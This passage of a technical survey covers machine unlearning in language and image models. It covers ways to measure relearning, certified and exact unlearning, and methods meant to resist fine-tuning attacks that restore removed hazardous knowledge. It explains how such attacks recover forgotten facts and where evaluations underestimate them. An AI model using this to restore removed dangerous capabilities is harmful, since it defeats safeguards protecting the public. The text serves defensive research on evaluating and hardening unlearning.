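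Relearning curves matter most when they cross. In the made-up example below, two unlearning methods start from the same accuracy on four-choice questions, and the attacker trains on forgotten facts that the questions don't cover. The figures are worst-case accuracies in per cent. The original model, given the same attack, scores 88 at every attack length.

| Training steps | Method A | Method B | Never-exposed model |
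|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 10 | 45 | 28 | 27 |
| 50 | 55 | 40 | 28 |
| 200 | 58 | 70 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 85 | 31 |

With a budget of 10 or 50 steps, method B looks much better. The curves cross at about step 130, and after 1,000 steps method A is better by 25 points. Excess recovery, the gap to the never-exposed model, is then 29 points for A and 54 for B, out of a possible 57. Method A seems to have removed about half of the knowledge and left the rest easy to recover with brief fine-tuning. Method B seems to have removed almost nothing, but recovering the knowledge takes more steps. Neither method is good, but a developer who is about to publish the weights should prefer A, while a company worried about customers who fine-tune its model briefly might prefer B.

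Papers often reduce a curve to one number, and the ranking of methods can depend on which number they choose. One option is the number of steps needed to reach an accuracy threshold. If accuracy rises in a straight line between the measured points, method A reaches 50 per cent after 30 steps and method B after 100, so B ranks higher. With a threshold of 70 per cent, B gets there after 200 steps and A never does, so A ranks higher.

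Another option is the area between a model's curve and the never-exposed model's curve. Dividing this area by the number of steps gives the average excess recovery during the attack. Over the first 200 steps, the average is 26 points for A and 21 for B, so B still scores better, even though the attacker has recovered more from B by step 200. Over 1,000 steps, it is 28 for A and 42 for B. A slow start keeps lowering the average long after the delay has stopped limiting recovery.

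### Relearning convergence delay

Tran and Woo developed the area into a formal measure. Their relearning convergence delay is

RCD = ∫₀^∞ [E(t) − E*] dt

where E(t) is the unlearned model's error on the forget set after t steps of retraining on that same set, and E* is the error of a model fully trained on it. The error can be the loss or the share of wrong answers. A larger value means slower relearning. Nobody can train forever, so in practice they add up the gap over a fixed number of steps, K.

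The measure combines the size of the initial gap with the speed at which it closes. Suppose one model starts with a gap of 2 that shrinks by 10 per cent at each step, and a second starts with a gap of 10 that halves at each step. The gaps add up to 2/0.1 = 20 for the first model and 10/0.5 = 20 for the second, so the two have the same delay. After five steps, though, the first gap is still 1.2, while the attacker has nearly closed the second, which is down to 0.3.

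Tran and Woo also prove an upper bound on the delay for plain gradient descent:

RCD ≤ (λ₁/λ_d) × (starting loss − lowest loss)

Here λ₁ and λ_d are the largest and smallest curvatures of the loss at the unlearned weights, over all directions in weight space. Their ratio is the condition number. When it is large, the loss resembles a long valley with steep sides and an almost level floor. The steps have to be small enough not to bounce off the sides, so progress along the floor is slow. The bound suggests that raising the loss on the forget set or raising the condition number would delay relearning. The paper's unlearning method raises the loss by gradient ascent and is meant to raise the condition number by mixing random noise into the weights.

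The proof assumes that training reaches the same best weights from any starting point, that the condition number falls throughout training, that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), and that each step has size 1/λ₁. These are strong assumptions. The loss of a language model is not convex, and training from different starting points generally ends at different weights. Large networks also have directions in which the loss is almost flat, so λ_d can be close to zero and the bound too large to be useful. Researchers can still measure the delay in such a model, but they can no longer infer much about it from the theory.

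Tran and Woo tested the measure on image classifiers and an image generator. They retrained the classifiers with plain gradient descent at step sizes of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶. For classifiers that had unlearned random images, the methods ranked the same at all three step sizes. For those that had unlearned whole classes, small steps brought the scores closer together, though the ranking mostly held. These results suggest that the ranking is fairly robust to step size, but they cover only one optimizer.

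The ranking changed with Adam, which Tran and Woo had to use for the image generator. Adding both gradient ascent and noise to the existing methods ESD and SALUN lowered their delays, from 538 to 517 for ESD and from 530 to 507 for SALUN. The versions meant to resist relearning therefore relearned slightly faster. Tran and Woo attribute this to the way Adam trains, which is plausible because Adam's rescaling partly compensates for the uneven curvature that slows plain gradient descent. The generator is also a different kind of model, so the optimizer may not be the only reason. Tran and Woo nevertheless claim in their abstract that both kinds of model resist relearning.

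A high delay can also come from damage to the model. SALUN had a high delay among the classifiers, but in one test its accuracy on the retained images was 57 per cent, against 93 per cent for a never-exposed model. Tran and Woo treat a longer delay as always better, but the never-exposed model's own delay would be a more natural target.

### Choosing the best reading

RTT slightly inflates its score because it chooses the learning rate and stopping point by accuracy on V, the same questions used to compute the score. If the 36 readings, six at each learning rate, were independent, the best reading from a model that only guesses would average about 32 per cent. Readings from the same attack are correlated, so the bias is smaller. Still, the 31.2 per cent that Deeb and Roger measured on a model that had never learned the invented birthdays is about what guessing and this selection could produce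 together.

An evaluator can avoid the bias by holding back part of T, choosing the learning rate and stopping point on that part, and testing on V once. This is also closer to a real attack, since an attacker looking for unknown facts can't grade the model on them. When T is too small to split, the evaluator can apply the same selection to the never-exposed model, so that both scores have a similar bias.

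Deeb and Roger's margin of error of 5.5 points covers only the random choice of test questions. If the errors in two such scores are independent, the margin for the difference between them is √2 times as large, or about 7.8 points. Halving either margin requires four times as many questions.

This margin also leaves out variation from random seeds, which affect the unlearning run, the order of the attack data and the split between T and V. The effect on unlearning can be large. In Toufikuzzaman and colleagues' main results, which use five seeds, the method BLURNPO averaged 0.154 on a combined score for forgetting and usefulness on one TOFU task, with a standard deviation of 0.20, while BLADE's scores hardly varied. An attack on a single BLURNPO model would therefore be weak evidence about the method.

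When an attacker can retry easily and recognize success, the highest score over several attack seeds is a better measure of danger than the average. A paper can also report the average, which shows what one attempt usually achieves.

### How large a budget is fair

There are practical arguments for a small attack budget. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that RTT takes more compute than simply testing a model, because it requires a search over settings. It can also seem unfair to blame an unlearning method for failing against an attacker who has enough data and compute to teach the subject to any model.

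There is a case for a larger attack budget when the weights are published, because the developer can't limit how long anyone trains them, and an attack that costs too much today may be cheap in a few years. For a hosted model, the provider can cap the length of a customer's training, and the evaluator can use that cap as the budget.

Much of the disagreement depends on the attack data. If T and V are independent, the evaluator can run a much longer attack without mistaking new learning for recovery, which Deeb and Roger see as the main advantage of their design. If the training and test questions come from related material, the evaluator must either use few facts or risk revealing the answers to the model.

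If the attack data do contain the answers, the budget has a natural limit, the point at which the never-exposed model has learned them too. The relearning curves of the unlearned and never-exposed models meet there, so a longer attack reveals nothing more. Until then, the gap between the curves shows how much work the attacker saves by starting from the unlearned model. Tests of models built from filtered data use far larger budgets than most unlearning papers do. No single budget suits every purpose, but a curve that runs from a few steps up to this limit lets readers find the result for the attacker they are worried about.

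A report of recovery should therefore state:

- whether the method is meant to remove knowledge or only to make it harder to reach, as Deeb and Roger recommend
- the source, number and length of the attack examples, and whether they contain any of the tested answers
- the batch size, number of steps, optimizer and learning rates, and whether the attack trained all the weights or an adapter
- how many settings and seeds the evaluator tried for each model, and which data decided the best one
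- the accuracy of the original, unlearned and never-exposed models at each step count, with the number of test questions and a confidence interval
- each model's general ability before and after the attack.

Deeb and Roger also ask researchers to release their unlearned models and code. Their own attack on RepNoise depended on such access, which let them run a wider search on the model its developers had supplied.

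## Whether exact and certified unlearning resist relearning

When an attack fails, a stronger one might still succeed, however large the first attack's budget was. Some unlearning methods come with a proof that covers every attack, including those nobody has tried. The proof is about how closely the unlearned model resembles one trained without the forget set.

### Exact unlearning

Exact unlearning produces a model drawn from the same probability distribution as a model trained without the forget set. The definition uses a distribution because random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, make two runs on the same data give different models. Nobody can therefore tell from the finished model whether the developer deleted the data or never used it.

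Retraining from scratch is exact unlearning. Sharded training, a method from Bourtoule and colleagues, reduces how much the developer has to retrain. The developer splits the training data into, say, 20 shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions, for example by majority vote. To delete one document, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it, which takes about a twentieth of the work. The result is exact because the other 19 models were never trained on the document.

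This saving requires a small forget set. Twenty documents placed at random land in about 13 of the 20 shards on average, and a whole subject such as virology would appear in all of them. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which seriously hurts language models because they need very large training sets. In practice, developers who want exact removal of a subject from a language model have to filter it out before pretraining.

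An exactly unlearned model has no excess recovery under any attack, apart from chance differences between runs, because it is itself a never-exposed model.

### The certified guarantee

Certified unlearning allows a small, proven difference from a model made without the forget set. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, give a definition that unifies several earlier ones. A is the training algorithm, D the training data, D_f the forget set and U the unlearning procedure. U is (ε, δ)-certified for A if there is a certifying algorithm Ā, which never receives the forget set, such that for every D, every D_f and every set O of possible models,

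Pr[U(A(D), D, D_f) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[Ā(D∖D_f) ∈ O] + δ

Pr[Ā(D∖D_f) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U(A(D), D, D_f) ∈ O] + δ

Here D∖D_f is the training data without the forget set. The first line limits how much more often the unlearned model can land in O than the reference model, which Ā produces. The second limits how much less often it can land there. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1 and about 2.7 when ε is 1. The allowance δ, often 0.00001, covers rare exceptions. Retraining gives ε = δ = 0.

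The certifying algorithm has to exist, but nobody needs to run it. The inequalities come from differential privacy, which requires a computation's output to depend very little on any one person's record.

### Why later changes to the weights cannot break it

Suppose an attacker takes a certified model, fine-tunes it and asks for a secret that appeared only in the forget set. The guarantee carries over to the attacked model in four steps:

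1. Fix every detail of the attack, including its data, learning rate and random seed. The attack is now a function that turns any set of weights into an attacked model.
2. Let O be the set of all weights for which this attack ends in a model that reveals the secret. Nobody could list this set, but the definition covers every possible O.
3. The attacked model reveals the secret exactly when the weights before the attack were in O. This is true of the certified model and the reference model alike, so the first inequality becomes

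   Pr[attacked certified model reveals it] ≤ e^ε × Pr[attacked reference model reveals it] + δ

4. If the attack involves random choices, the inequality holds for each random seed and therefore also for the average over seeds.

Researchers in differential privacy call this the post-processing property. It holds however much data or compute the attacker has. The attacker can train on the forget set, because the inequality holds separately for every choice of D and D_f, and O can depend on both. A search over learning rates counts as one large attack. Rounding is an attack that needs no data, so forgotten text can return at 4 bits only about as often as the rounded reference model produces it. The argument does not help against an attacker who also has the original model, which still contains the removed knowledge.

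*Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports a proof that, when devices train a model together without a central server, fine-tuning the unlearned model on retained data keeps the certificate. Certified methods depend on this because they usually damage the model and have to repair it afterwards.

### How much recovery a given ε allows

The table gives the highest success rate that the guarantee allows for an attack on a certified model, with δ at 0.00001.

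| What the attacker wants | Success on the reference model | Limit at ε = 0.1 | Limit at ε = 1 | Limit at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random six-digit number | 0.0001% | 0.0011% | 0.0013% | 0.30% |
| A secret that comes out once in 100 attacks | 1% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 99.97% |
| The answer to one four-choice question | 31% | 34% | 75% | 99.98% |

For the secret in the second row, the limit at ε = 1 is 0.01 times e, or about 0.027. At ε = 8 the factor is 2,981, so the first inequality gives a limit of nearly 30, which has no effect because a probability cannot exceed 1. The 99.97 per cent limit, which is too high to be useful in practice, comes from applying the second inequality to failures. The reference model fails to reveal the secret 99 per cent of the time, so the certified model must fail at least 1/2,981 as often, or about 0.03 per cent of the time.

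The guarantee is much stronger for a whole test than for one question. Suppose the forget set contains 157 independent facts, as many as Deeb and Roger test in each run, and the attacked reference model answers each one correctly with probability 0.31. Its chance of getting more than half of them right is about 4 in 10 million. Even at ε = 8, an attacked certified model would do so at most about once in a thousand times. This holds only if the certificate covers all 157 facts together.

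A certificate also limits how well the examiner in Deeb and Roger's definition can do. Suppose the examiner has to tell from the weights whether the training data gave the WHO's founding year as 1948 or 1949. If only the forget set mentions the year, the reference model is the same in both cases, so an examiner who studies it is wrong half the time on average. An examiner who studies the certified model must be wrong at least 1/e^ε times as often, ignoring δ, and so is right at most 55 per cent of the time at ε = 0.1 and at most 82 per cent at ε = 1. Only exact unlearning fully meets their definition, but a certificate with a very small ε comes close.

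### Relearning can still be fast

A certificate limits how far the unlearned model can differ from the reference model after both are attacked, but the reference model may itself learn the forgotten material quickly. A model trained extensively on Spanish but never on Portuguese would probably learn Portuguese in far fewer steps than a model trained only on English. In the extreme case, Rosati and colleagues' one-number model learns every answer in a single gradient step.

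The second inequality also means that a certified model can't relearn much more slowly than the reference model. If the reference model learns the forget set within 100 steps in 99 runs out of 100, a certified model with ε = 1 must do so in at least 97. A method that slows relearning far below the reference model's pace therefore can't be certified with a small ε.

### Listed data and knowledge

The forget set in the definition is a list of training examples, and Koloskova and colleagues distinguish their aim, removing particular samples, from removing a topic such as Harry Potter. A certificate therefore has the same weakness as the retraining definition, since a fact can survive if the retained data also state it. If a private phone number appears in an email in the forget set and in a forwarded copy that nobody found, the certificate is still correct, but it doesn't protect the number.

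Listing everything on a subject is hard, and for some methods a long list also weakens the proof. One such method is to train the original model with differential privacy, which needs no unlearning step later. Koloskova and colleagues point out that a guarantee of (ε, δ) for one record becomes (kε, k e^(kε) δ) for k records. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.00001 and 100 records, the new ε is 10 and the new δ is about 22, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

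### Which model serves as the reference

Wu and colleagues compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set. Koloskova and colleagues also run the unlearning procedure on the retrained model, with no data left to remove. They do this because many certified methods add random noise, which would distinguish the unlearned model from a noiseless retrained one, and adding the same noise to both makes them comparable.

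An unlearning certificate is not evidence that the resulting model is useful. A procedure that sets every weight to zero would be perfectly certified, because it gives the same useless result from any starting model. Dolgova and Stich (2026) say explicitly in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* that the guarantee does not certify usefulness.

Noise added during unlearning can slow later learning in both the unlearned model and a never-exposed reference model that received the same noise. A never-exposed model without noise may learn at a different speed from both. An evaluator checking a certificate should therefore put the never-exposed model through the unlearning procedure before attacking it.

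### Noisy fine-tuning

The method of Koloskova and colleagues trains the original model on the retained data while adding noise. In the main version, the developer first shrinks the weights, if necessary, until their overall size (the square root of the sum of their squares) is at most C₀. Each step then updates the weights x by

x ← x − γ(g + λx) + noise

Here γ is the learning rate and g is the gradient on retained data, scaled down to size C₁ if it is larger. The term λx, known as weight decay, pulls every weight towards zero. The noise is drawn independently for each weight from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. After enough noisy steps to reach the guarantee, the developer continues with ordinary fine-tuning.

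This works because the noise hides whatever gap remains between a run that starts from the original model and one that starts from a retrained model. After the first shrinking, the two are at most 2C₀ apart. At every step, weight decay multiplies the gap by (1 − γλ), while the gradients widen it by at most 2γC₁. The method never uses the forget set.

Spreading the noise over many steps greatly reduces how much each step needs. A simpler method adds all the noise at once, with

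σ² = 8 C₀² ln(1.25/δ) / ε²

With C₀ = 20, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise added to each weight has a standard deviation σ of about 194, which would destroy any ordinary network. One of Koloskova and colleagues' runs used the same C₀ with σ = 0.25 in each of 30 steps.

### Proofs that hold for every way of training

Koloskova and colleagues count it as an advantage that their proof makes no assumptions about the loss function or how the developer trained the original model. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, proves that a guarantee this general has a drawback. If an unlearning procedure is certified for every training algorithm at once, its output is nearly the same whether it starts from the trained model or a blank one.

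The proof uses an algorithm that trains a model normally unless the data contain one particular marker example, in which case it returns a blank model. Suppose a developer trains on a dataset without the marker, then uses the unlearning procedure to remove some documents. In a second case, the dataset also contains the marker, and the developer removes it along with the same documents. The retained data are identical, so both results must be close to the same reference model and therefore to each other. But the procedure started from a trained model in the first case and a blank one in the second. The trained model therefore contributed almost nothing, and any ability in the result must come from the retained data. Gunn describes such methods as essentially "re-training in disguise".

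What "almost" means here depends on ε. The argument applies the guarantee twice, so at ε = 1 a probability can still differ by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4 between the two starting points. The trained model could therefore still help somewhat.

Koloskova and colleagues report that their method needs fewer passes through the data than retraining. On CIFAR-10, it reached 40 per cent accuracy after 10 passes, against 18 per cent for retraining. They attribute this to useful information that survives the noisy steps, even though accuracy falls to almost zero during them.

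The reported settings for the run with σ = 0.25 make this explanation doubtful. With γ = 0.01 and λ = 50, weight decay halves every weight at each step, so after 30 steps the original weights have shrunk to about a billionth of their size. The gradient can move the 20,000 weights by at most 0.1 in total per step, while the noise moves them by about 35. The model that enters ordinary fine-tuning is therefore almost pure noise, and it may be a better starting point than the one used for retraining. Running the same procedure from random weights would test this.

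Dolgova and Stich reach a conclusion like Gunn's with a different argument. Suppose noisy fine-tuning turns the original model into a good one within T steps, failing 1 per cent of the time. If the certificate covers every starting point, then at ε = 1 the same T steps must also turn a randomly initialized model into a good one, failing at most about 2.7 per cent of the time. The developer could then have retrained from scratch in T steps, so unlearning saved no training steps.

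They avoid this by weakening the guarantee to cover only the actual distance between the original model and its retrained counterpart, which is usually much smaller than 2C₀. They estimate this distance by training ten pairs of models with the same random seeds and data order, where only one model in each pair is trained on a typical forget set. The certificate holds only if the estimate is large enough for the case at hand. A developer can reuse the estimate for similar requests, but ten pairs of pretraining runs would be far too expensive for a large language model.

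Gunn's own proposal also depends on storing extra information during training, which it later uses to predict how the model would have answered if it hadn't been trained on chosen examples. These predictions could help a provider decide what a hosted model should say, but the weights don't change, so someone who downloads the weights would still have everything the model learned.

### Model sizes and the cost in accuracy

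Koloskova and colleagues certified networks of about 4,000 and 20,000 weights at ε = 1, with a tenth of the training data as the forget set. They also certified a small network on top of a frozen ResNet-18, an image model trained on public data. The certificate covers the whole model because the frozen part never learned from the forget set. This version reached 85 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 9 passes, 10 per cent sooner than retraining. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it reached 60 per cent after 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining. Training with differential privacy stayed below 20 per cent on CIFAR-100, even with the much weaker guarantee of ε = 50.

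The same approach could work for facts that a company adds to a public language model through a small adapter, but it can't remove what the model learned in pretraining.

The noise does more damage to larger networks because its total size grows with the square root of the number of weights, while the limit on the gradient's size stays the same. Going from 20,000 weights to the seven billion of Llama-2-7B would make the noise about 590 times larger for the same σ. Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their method. When Dolgova and Stich applied the method to ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88 per cent to below 20 and did not recover after 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning.

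Their remedy divides the weights into blocks and adds noise to one block at a time. Each weight in the chosen block receives as much noise as before, but with ten equal blocks the total noise in each step is about a third as large, and the model can adjust between blocks. In a test that removed one CIFAR-10 class, the method took 0.85 minutes, compared with 46 for retraining. Test accuracy was 83.4 per cent, compared with 86.1 for the retrained model.

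### Relearning tests on certified models

Researchers have tested two of the certified methods for relearning. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, use one large correction based on the curvature of the loss to estimate the weights that retraining without the forget set would produce, then add noise in proportion to the possible error. They trained each unlearned model on the forget set and counted the passes it needed to bring the loss below a threshold. Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, use a similar correction for developers who no longer have the original data, only a substitute dataset. They counted the training iterations a model needed to regain its performance on the forgotten examples. Their main classifiers are linear and take ResNet-18 image features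 as input.

| Paper | Pictures | Retrained model | Certified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Handwritten digits | 25 | 24 |
| Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 17 | 25 |
| Zhang and colleagues | House numbers | 7 | 9 |
| Basaran and colleagues | CIFAR-10, substitute data least similar | 14 | 23 |
| Basaran and colleagues | CIFAR-10, substitute data most similar | 7 | 32 |
| Basaran and colleagues | Dog breeds, substitute data least similar | 70 | 15 |
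| Basaran and colleagues | Dog breeds, substitute data most similar | 19 | 16 |

Some pairs agree closely, as a good certificate would predict. Others differ several-fold in both directions, and the retrained model's time on the dog pictures ranges from 19 to 70. The counts vary too much to show whether a certificate is accurate.

Zhang and colleagues first used the original model's loss on the forget set as the threshold, but most methods reached it within one pass. They then chose a lower threshold by hand to tell the methods apart, so the size of the differences partly reflects that choice.

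Their certificate is also weaker than the stated ε. The proof requires limits on how sharply the loss can curve. Nobody can calculate these for a real network, so Zhang and colleagues treat them as adjustable settings, which they acknowledge makes the certified level imprecise. The smallest error limit they report for the CIFAR-10 network is 43.8. With that limit, their formula requires noise with a standard deviation of about 212 per weight at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. Noise that large would destroy the network, yet its test score was 83.0 both before and after unlearning, so the noise they added must have been far smaller and the real ε far larger than 1.

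The unlearned network also scored 87.8 on the forgotten pictures, close to the original's 88.0, while the retrained network scored 82.7. Unlearning may have changed the network very little. Basaran and colleagues adjust the constants in their proof in the same way and, on real data, estimate how much the substitute dataset differs from the original, so their certificates are approximate too.

All these tests used image classifiers, the largest of which was ResNet-18 with about 11 million weights, so they are weak evidence about language models with billions of weights.

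### Why passing a relearning test gives no certificate

A certificate covers every attack and the whole distribution of models that an unlearning procedure could produce, while a relearning test usually tries a few attacks on one model from one run. Even a thorough evaluator couldn't check an allowance of δ = 0.00001 by experiment, since events that rare appear about once in 100,000 runs.

Relearning tests can disprove a certificate, however. Suppose an evaluator repeats the unlearning 100 times with fresh random seeds, attacks each resulting model, and recovers a secret from 60 of them. The same attack on 100 reference models recovers it from one. The inequality then requires e^ε to be about 60 or more, so ε would be at least 4.1. Allowing for chance in both counts lowers this bound to about 2.2, which is still enough to reject a claimed ε of 1. This check is most useful for certificates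 such as Zhang and colleagues', whose proofs rely on constants that nobody has measured.

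## Unlearning updates designed to resist retraining

Certified unlearning has so far worked only on small networks, so making a language model withstand retraining requires methods without formal guarantees. Several of these recent methods start from the existing weights and change how unlearning updates them.

### Forgetting that extends to nearby weights

Fine-tuning moves the weights in small steps, so one defence is to look for a place where the model has forgotten and would still have forgotten after a small move in any direction. A general training technique called sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) does this, and Fan and colleagues applied it to unlearning in 2025. In its standard form, with a forgetting loss L in place of the usual loss, the objective is

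minimize over θ: [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + δ) ] + αR(θ)

δ is any change to the weights no larger than ρ, and R is the loss on the retain set. Finding the worst δ exactly would be too slow, so each training step approximates it. The optimizer moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises L fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This takes about two gradient computations per step instead of one.

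Even a perfect solution protects only against weight changes up to size ρ, and a long attack can move the weights further. The formula also has no term for what the weights contain, so a fact could remain in them and stay hidden under every change up to that size.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* compares its own method with SAM. It unlearns facts from Llama 3.1 8B, retrains the model on 80 per cent of them and tests it on the rest. Accuracy here is the average probability the model gives to the right option. With gradient ascent, accuracy on cybersecurity questions after retraining was 57.0 per cent without SAM and 57.7 with it, against 57.6 for the original model before any retraining. SAM also made almost no difference on the dates of historical events, but it helped somewhat on biology, lowering accuracy from 69.0 to 62.4 per cent. The results with NPO were similar.

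The comparison is somewhat uneven because the researchers stopped each method at a different level of damage to ordinary text. In the cybersecurity runs, gradient ascent raised the loss on encyclopedia text by 50 per cent, while adding SAM raised it by only 10. SAM therefore achieved about the same forgetting with less damage, but it did not keep the knowledge from returning.

### Pushing the model away from its original weights

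Siddiqui and colleagues, who found that image classifiers can recover forgotten pictures by training on the retain set alone, blamed unlearning methods that hardly move the weights. Their remedy is to reward movement:

loss = R(θ) − λ‖θ − θ₀‖

where θ₀ is the original weights and λ sets the strength of the reward. A simpler variant adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set. A third raises the loss at the midpoint between the old and new weights, to put a barrier between them, but it resisted attacks less well than the other two.

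The first two variants never train on the forget set. They disturb the whole network and then retrain it on the retain set, so whatever the retain set does not support should fade.

On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures, the noise method left accuracy on the forgotten pictures at 58.6 per cent after ten further passes through the retain set, compared with about 50 per cent for the never-exposed model. On higher-resolution photographs, accuracy ended at 73.9 per cent with the distance reward, compared with 63.5 per cent for the never-exposed model and 93.4 per cent with SCRUB, an older method. The distance reward therefore exceeded the never-exposed model by about ten points, about a third of SCRUB's excess. When ten forgotten pictures were added to the attack, accuracy rose to 75.8 per cent with the distance reward and 64.2 per cent for the never-exposed model.

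The protection lowers accuracy elsewhere. After the CIFAR-10 attack, the network treated with noise scored 89.6 per cent on new pictures, against 93.7 for one that unlearning had barely changed. Siddiqui and colleagues found the same trade-off across methods, with the most resistant ones scoring lowest. The settings may not transfer between networks either. When Siddiqui and colleagues reused the settings chosen for an 11-million-weight network on one with 21 million weights, the distance reward became susceptible to relearning. The appendix that reports this also lists the distance reward among the robust methods, so it is unclear whether it resists relearning on the larger network.

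Unlearning for 100 passes took about 2.5 hours and training the original network took about 3, so there is little reason to unlearn instead of retraining. The noise method needs much less time. After a single pass of unlearning, the attack restored accuracy to only 61.1 per cent.

A bigger obstacle for language models is the retain set, which in these experiments was all the training data except 500 pictures. A developer who damaged a language model and rebuilt it from a small retain set would remove the forbidden subject but also lose much other knowledge. Rebuilding it from the whole pretraining corpus would amount to training it again. Moving the weights without rebuilding the model isn't enough. Chen and colleagues added a large amount of noise to a language model, and it lost almost no knowledge.

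Siddiqui and colleagues also rounded the weights of their unlearned networks. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures stayed where unlearning had left it until the precision fell to about 8 bits, when the networks collapsed. This was true even for SCRUB, although fine-tuning almost completely restores its accuracy on those pictures. Passing a rounding test is therefore weak evidence that a network will resist retraining, at least for small image models.

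### Training towards a fixed refusal

JensUn, the method proposed in *Unlearning That Lasts*, changes the loss. It trains the model to answer forgotten questions with "No idea", repeated to the length of the original answer, and to keep its old predictions on the retain set. For both purposes it uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions P and Q are:

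JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = ½(P + Q)

loss = λ_F × JSD(model, refusal) + λ_R × JSD(model, original model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the two JSD terms are sums over the tokens of the forget set and the retain set. Unlike the gradient ascent loss, this loss is bounded above and below.

JensUn's main advantage comes at the start of unlearning, when the model gives the refusal a probability q close to zero. Training towards the refusal with ordinary KL produces a gradient of size 2(1 − q) on the logits, while JSD produces one of size q(1 − q) log((1 + q)/q). If q is 0.001, these are about 2 and 0.007. The retain term has no gradient yet, because the model still matches the original, so nothing offsets the large KL updates and they damage general ability early on. JensUn's updates start small, and the two terms stay roughly balanced.

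That explains the model's usefulness better than it explains the model's resistance to relearning. The researchers say the balanced loss leads to smaller changes to the original model, which seems to conflict with the finding from image classifiers that larger changes make a model more resistant to relearning.

The main test used 100 questions on five little-known historical subjects, such as the Cod Wars and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, which Llama 3.2 3B had learned about in pretraining. The answers were names, dates and places that are hard to guess. Each question was asked in 15 paraphrases, with and without other solved questions before it, and the model was counted as remembering the answer if it got any version right. The original model scored 76 per cent.

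The researchers then fine-tuned the unlearned models on unrelated data or on the retain set, which covers neighbouring subjects such as the Apollo missions and the eruption of Pompeii. The table gives percentage accuracy on the forgotten questions. The win rate, measured before the attack, compares each unlearned model's general answers with the original model's, and 0.5 means they are equally good.

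| Method | Unlearning steps | Before attack | After unrelated data | After retain set | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 400 | 1 | 48 | 53 | 0.15 |
| KL towards a refusal | 400 | 2 | 43 | 51 | 0.38 |
| RMU | 400 | 11 | 14 | 23 | 0.36 |
| JensUn | 200 | 0 | 3 | 23 | 0.48 |
| JensUn | 400 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.53 |

Doubling the length of unlearning made JensUn much more robust but did not help the other methods nearly as much. The attack was mild, though. It left RMU at 23 per cent, whereas retraining on other forgotten facts usually restores RMU models to near their original accuracy.

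The attack that trained on two of the five forgotten subjects was a harder test, but it brought back only 9 of the 60 answers about the other three. When only the Salem witch trials were unlearned, training on up to 10 of the 20 questions about them brought back at most one of the remaining answers. These are good results, but the two-subject attack trained on only 40 facts, compared with 628 in Deeb and Roger's attack.

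None of this shows whether JensUn removes the facts. The loss scores only what the model outputs, so a model that still holds the facts can achieve a low loss by refusing to answer, and longer unlearning may only make the refusals harder to undo. An evaluator could count how many of the failed answers after an attack are refusals and how many are wrong guesses. A stronger check would be to supply the first words of the true answer, which recovered about 90 per cent of the names in Yoon and colleagues' experiment with invented authors.

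The method also does more damage to knowledge the model should keep when the subjects to be forgotten are broader. When Phi-3 Mini had to forget ten famous people, JensUn cut accuracy on direct questions about them from 78.6 to 6.1 per cent, but accuracy on questions about related people and things fell from 60.8 to 42.4 per cent. With 20 people and the same settings, forgetting was weaker, and the model still answered 16.9 per cent of the direct questions correctly.

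### Changing what relearning restores least

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* bases its method, minor-component unlearning (MCU), on a principal component analysis of the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B's feed-forward blocks on the forget set. A few dominant directions account for nearly all the variation in these outputs, and many minor directions account for the rest.

They then measured how far unlearning moved the activations along each direction, and how much of that movement a relearning attack reversed. Unlearning moved the activations mainly along the dominant directions, and the attack often reversed more than 90 per cent of that movement. It reversed much less of the movement along the minor directions. This pattern held for all six versions of the unlearning methods they examined, including NPO and RMU.

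A simplified model of training gives an explanation. If σ² is the variance of the activations along a direction, then after T steps of relearning

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where c is a constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time the attack has reversed 99 per cent of the change along the first, it has reversed about 4.5 per cent along the second.

MCU therefore removes the dominant directions before computing the loss. It takes K directions v, the average activation plus the K − 1 strongest components, and subtracts their share from each activation h:

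P(h) = h − Σ ⟨h, v⟩ v

The best version applies this to a loss called MLP Breaking, which pushes the output of each feed-forward block until it is perpendicular to what the original model produced. With h₀ for the original output, the loss is the average over tokens of

max(0, ⟨P(h), P(h₀)⟩ / ‖P(h₀)‖²)

This equals 1 at the start, when h and h₀ are the same, and 0 once the two are perpendicular.

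MCU had most of its effect when combined with collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), an earlier technique that filters common directions out of the weight updates instead of the loss. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, after the attack. The attack made 100 passes through its training questions for the two WMDP subjects and 30 for historical dates.

| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Dates |
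|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, not attacked | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8 | 58.8 | 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 52.0 | 57.5 | 49.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 37.2 | 29.7 | 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 28.5 | 31.4 | 36.9 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 31.6 | 26.4 | 30.9 |

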